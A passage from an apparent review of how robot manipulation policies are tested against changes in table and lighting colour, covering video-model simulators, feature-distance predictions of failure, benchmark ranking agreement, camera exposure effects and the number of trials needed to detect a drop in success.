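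*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a video generator in place of a physics simulator. An image editor adds a red, green or blue cloth to a photograph of the scene. The policy then chooses actions, the generator produces the camera images that should follow, and people judge whether the task succeeded. The team compared the predicted outcomes with more than 1,600 real trials, using eight versions of its policy in ordinary scenes and five in altered ones.

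For the strongest version, the generator correctly predicted that a new cloth would reduce success more than extra objects would, but less than an unfamiliar target object. The correlation between predicted and real success across the kinds of change was 0.86. If this figure is based on only the four kinds of change, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about one time in seven. Predicted success was consistently lower than real success.

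Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, didn't simulate any movement at all. Their method works as follows:

1. Edit 100 photographs from the start of ordinary episodes, for example to make the table blue.
2. Pass each one through the policy's own network and measure how far its features are from those of the nearest training images.
3. Flag the photograph as abnormal if the distance exceeds a threshold, set so that the share of ordinary photographs flagged equals the policy's ordinary failure rate.
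4. Predict a success rate of one minus the share flagged.

The test of these predictions covered two policies, 12 changes and more than 500 real trials. Six of the changes made the light or the table red, green or blue. For one policy, the predicted and real rankings of the changes had a correlation of 0.8, and the predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points. For the other, the correlation was 0.7 and the average error was 19 points. Chance alone would produce an error of about 10 points, since a success rate measured over 20 real trials has a standard error of about 11 points.

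A distance between features can rank whole conditions, which is encouraging because LeWorldModel's prediction error did not reliably show which plans would fail. But the 12 changes also included a different table height, which cut one policy's success from about 65% to 10%. Some of the agreement between feature distance and policy success comes from large differences like that one, and the method may be worse at telling a harmful table colour from a harmless one.

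A result for one policy may not hold for another. RT-1's success rate fell by about a quarter with patterned tables, both in simulation and in the real world. *RoboLab* (2026), which tested newer policies in simulation, reports losses below 5% with new table and background textures, and success rates of 90% to 100% under altered lighting.

### Agreement about which policy is better

Several recent benchmarks compare their rankings with those from RoboArena, a network of seven institutions where people run two policies on a real robot without knowing which is which and choose the better one. Each policy gets an Elo rating from these comparisons, as in chess. *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares these ratings with policies' success on its own simulated tasks for one-armed and two-armed robots.

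| Policy | RoboArena rating | MESA, one arm | MESA, two arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG-Bin | 771 | Not tested | 18.3 |
| π₀ | 1,449 | 31.7 | 29.6 |
| PG-FM | 1,527 | 22.8 | 30.4 |
| π₀-FAST | 1,564 | 35.3 | 39.4 |
| π₀.₅ | 1,594 | 52.0 | 48.7 |

The two-armed ranking matches RoboArena exactly. The one-armed ranking swaps π₀ and PG-FM, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. However, a random ordering of four policies would have a correlation of at least 0.8 one time in six.

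This agreement provides almost no evidence about colour. MESA tests new positions, new objects, new categories of object and new combinations of tasks, but none of its test sets isolates colour or lighting. The closest example is on the project's website, where policies trained with a red bell pepper had difficulty identifying a green one. RoboArena doesn't isolate colour either. *RoboColosseum* (2026) points out that RoboArena's open-ended design makes it difficult to vary one factor at a time.

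The comparison between RoboArena and MESA is also between training methods rather than finished robots. RoboArena's policies learned from real data, while Wilcox and colleagues retrained the same designs on MESA's simulated data. When they tested the policies trained on real data directly in MESA, success rates were too low to rank them.

Other studies disagree about how well simulators rank policies in general. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 with results from 752 RoboArena trials of picking up objects. *AnyRank* (2026) found that existing simulators and video models "yield only weak predictors of real-world performance" when the starting conditions are varied. Its results for seven RoboArena policies suggest that a single weak policy may explain some of the disagreement. PG-Bin is so much worse than the others that including it produces a high correlation, but the predictions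 gave no strong ranking of the other six. The two-armed MESA comparison also includes PG-Bin.

Sometimes the real trials are too inconclusive to check a simulation against. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) compared two policies on five real tasks, but only two tasks showed clearly which policy was better. Both simulated versions matched the real result on one of those two tasks but not on the other.

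### What a simulator leaves out

Changing a real tablecloth can also change how the rest of the image looks, because many cameras adjust their exposure to keep the average brightness steady. Suppose a camera is set to keep the average at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the table fills nearly the whole image, and a grey block reflects 30% of the light.

| Table | Light reflected by the table | Camera multiplies brightness by | Block appears as |
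|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 20% | 2 | 0.6 |
| White | 80% | 0.5 | 0.15 |

When a white table replaces a darker one, a camera with automatic exposure may darken the whole image, leaving the pixels of an unchanged block a quarter as bright as before. A simulator with fixed exposure would change only the table's pixels, so a policy could pass the simulated test and still fail the real one. Automatic white balance can similarly change the block's colour in the image.

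Where a shiny surface reflects a lamp strongly enough, the glare pushes pixels to their maximum value, and they no longer show an object's colour or edges. The bright spot also moves when a camera on the robot's wrist moves. A coloured surface, such as a red cloth, reflects some of its colour onto the objects lying on it, which a simple renderer does not simulate.

A developer can add these effects to a simulator only with good models of the camera, lamps and materials. Li and colleagues describe realistic materials and lighting as an open research problem. They avoided part of this problem by placing a real photograph behind the simulated objects. They also noticed that the real arm's colour changed as it moved, so they averaged their results over four versions of its colour.

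Edited photographs and generated videos also have faults. Majumdar and colleagues' edits changed the colour of the light but not the shadows, and objects appeared from nowhere in the Gemini Robotics Team's videos. Still, what a simulator leaves out doesn't always matter much. When Pumacay and colleagues used a real coloured spotlight, average success was within 5 points of the simulated figure.

### What a sound test needs

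Most of these requirements cost little in a simulator. Each one prevents a specific mistake.

- *A matched baseline.* The unchanged and recoloured scenes need the same starts and goals. Without this, harder starting positions can look like an effect of colour, as they did for DINO-WM. It is possible on real robots too. Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, used the same grid of nine object positions in every condition.
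- *One change at a time, then combinations.* *RoboSnap* (2026) describes real trials that turn off the room light or cover the table with a cloth, but never both, so that any loss has one cause. Combinations matter because losses can compound. One of Stone and colleagues' agents, trained with such distractions, kept 91% of its reward with camera changes, 95% with new colours and 59% with new backgrounds. Multiplying these gives 51%, but with all three it kept only 37%.
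- *Graded severity.* A single score depends on how strong a change the designer happened to choose, while a series of them shows where performance starts to fail. The test should also cover different hues, since LeWorldModel coped with a green canvas and failed on a red one.
- *Task success as well as reward.* Either one alone can mislead, as with the KAGE-Bench characters that covered most of the level but almost never finished it.
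- *Checkpoints chosen without the test scenes.* Picking the version of a network that does best in the new colours, as the KAGE-Bench tests did, overstates the success to expect after deployment.
- *A statement of whether the goal image changed.* A planner faces a different test when its goal image keeps the old colours than when both images change, and a success rate alone doesn't show which test the researchers ran.
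- *Enough trials, and more than one training run.* Extra episodes with one trained network can't show how much the result depends on its random seed.

### How many trials separate 80% from 70%?

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of trials in its training colours, and an engineer wants to know whether a new wall colour lowers this to 70%. Two conventional choices fix the size of the test. If the colour has no effect, the test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time, which gives the number 1.96. If the fall is real, the test should detect it 80% of the time, which gives 0.84. The number of trials needed in each condition is then

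n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² = 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01 ≈ 290

or about 580 in total. At two minutes each, including the time to reset the table, that is more than 19 hours of robot time for one colour. The squared difference in the denominator is what makes small effects so expensive, since detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many trials.

The same formula shows what smaller and larger tests can detect.

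| Trials per condition | Chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% | Fall from 80% that it detects four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11% | 40 points |
| 50 | 21% | 25 points |
| 150 | 52% | 14 points |
| 290 | 80% | 10 points |
| 2,000 | Over 99% | 4 points |

Majumdar and colleagues ran at least 20 real trials per condition, and the Push-T colour scores almost certainly come from 50 episodes each. *RoboDojo* (2026) uses 150 simulated trials per task, and LIBERO-Plus has 2,000 trials for each kind of change. With 20 trials, a test would usually miss a real 10-point drop in a robot's score, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence that a new colour is safe.

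Running both colours from identical starting positions in a simulator, and comparing the results pair by pair, can reduce the number of runs needed. In the best case, where the new colour turns some successes into failures and never the reverse, about 80 pairs are enough to detect the same fall in success rate. If the results within each pair are unrelated, pairing does not reduce the number of runs.

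Testing many factors makes a false alarm more likely. With 14 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. An engineer who finds one harmful colour among 14 changes should repeat that test with new episodes before acting on the result.

### What developers have documented

Google DeepMind has published tests of how its own policies handle changes in appearance, and in one case it used the resulting predictions to guide further training. Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions their method predicted would be worst: blue light, a blue table and a different table height. Success in those conditions rose to between two and seven times its earlier level. It also rose two- to fivefold under the other coloured lights and tables, for which they had collected no new demonstrations.

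Neither that paper nor the Gemini Robotics Team's paper sets a minimum success rate that a robot must reach before release. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) recommends testing policies with new textures and lighting. Sedlacek and colleagues conclude from their simulated results that current models aren't ready to work autonomously in the real world. These findings and recommendations don't oblige a manufacturer to run any test.
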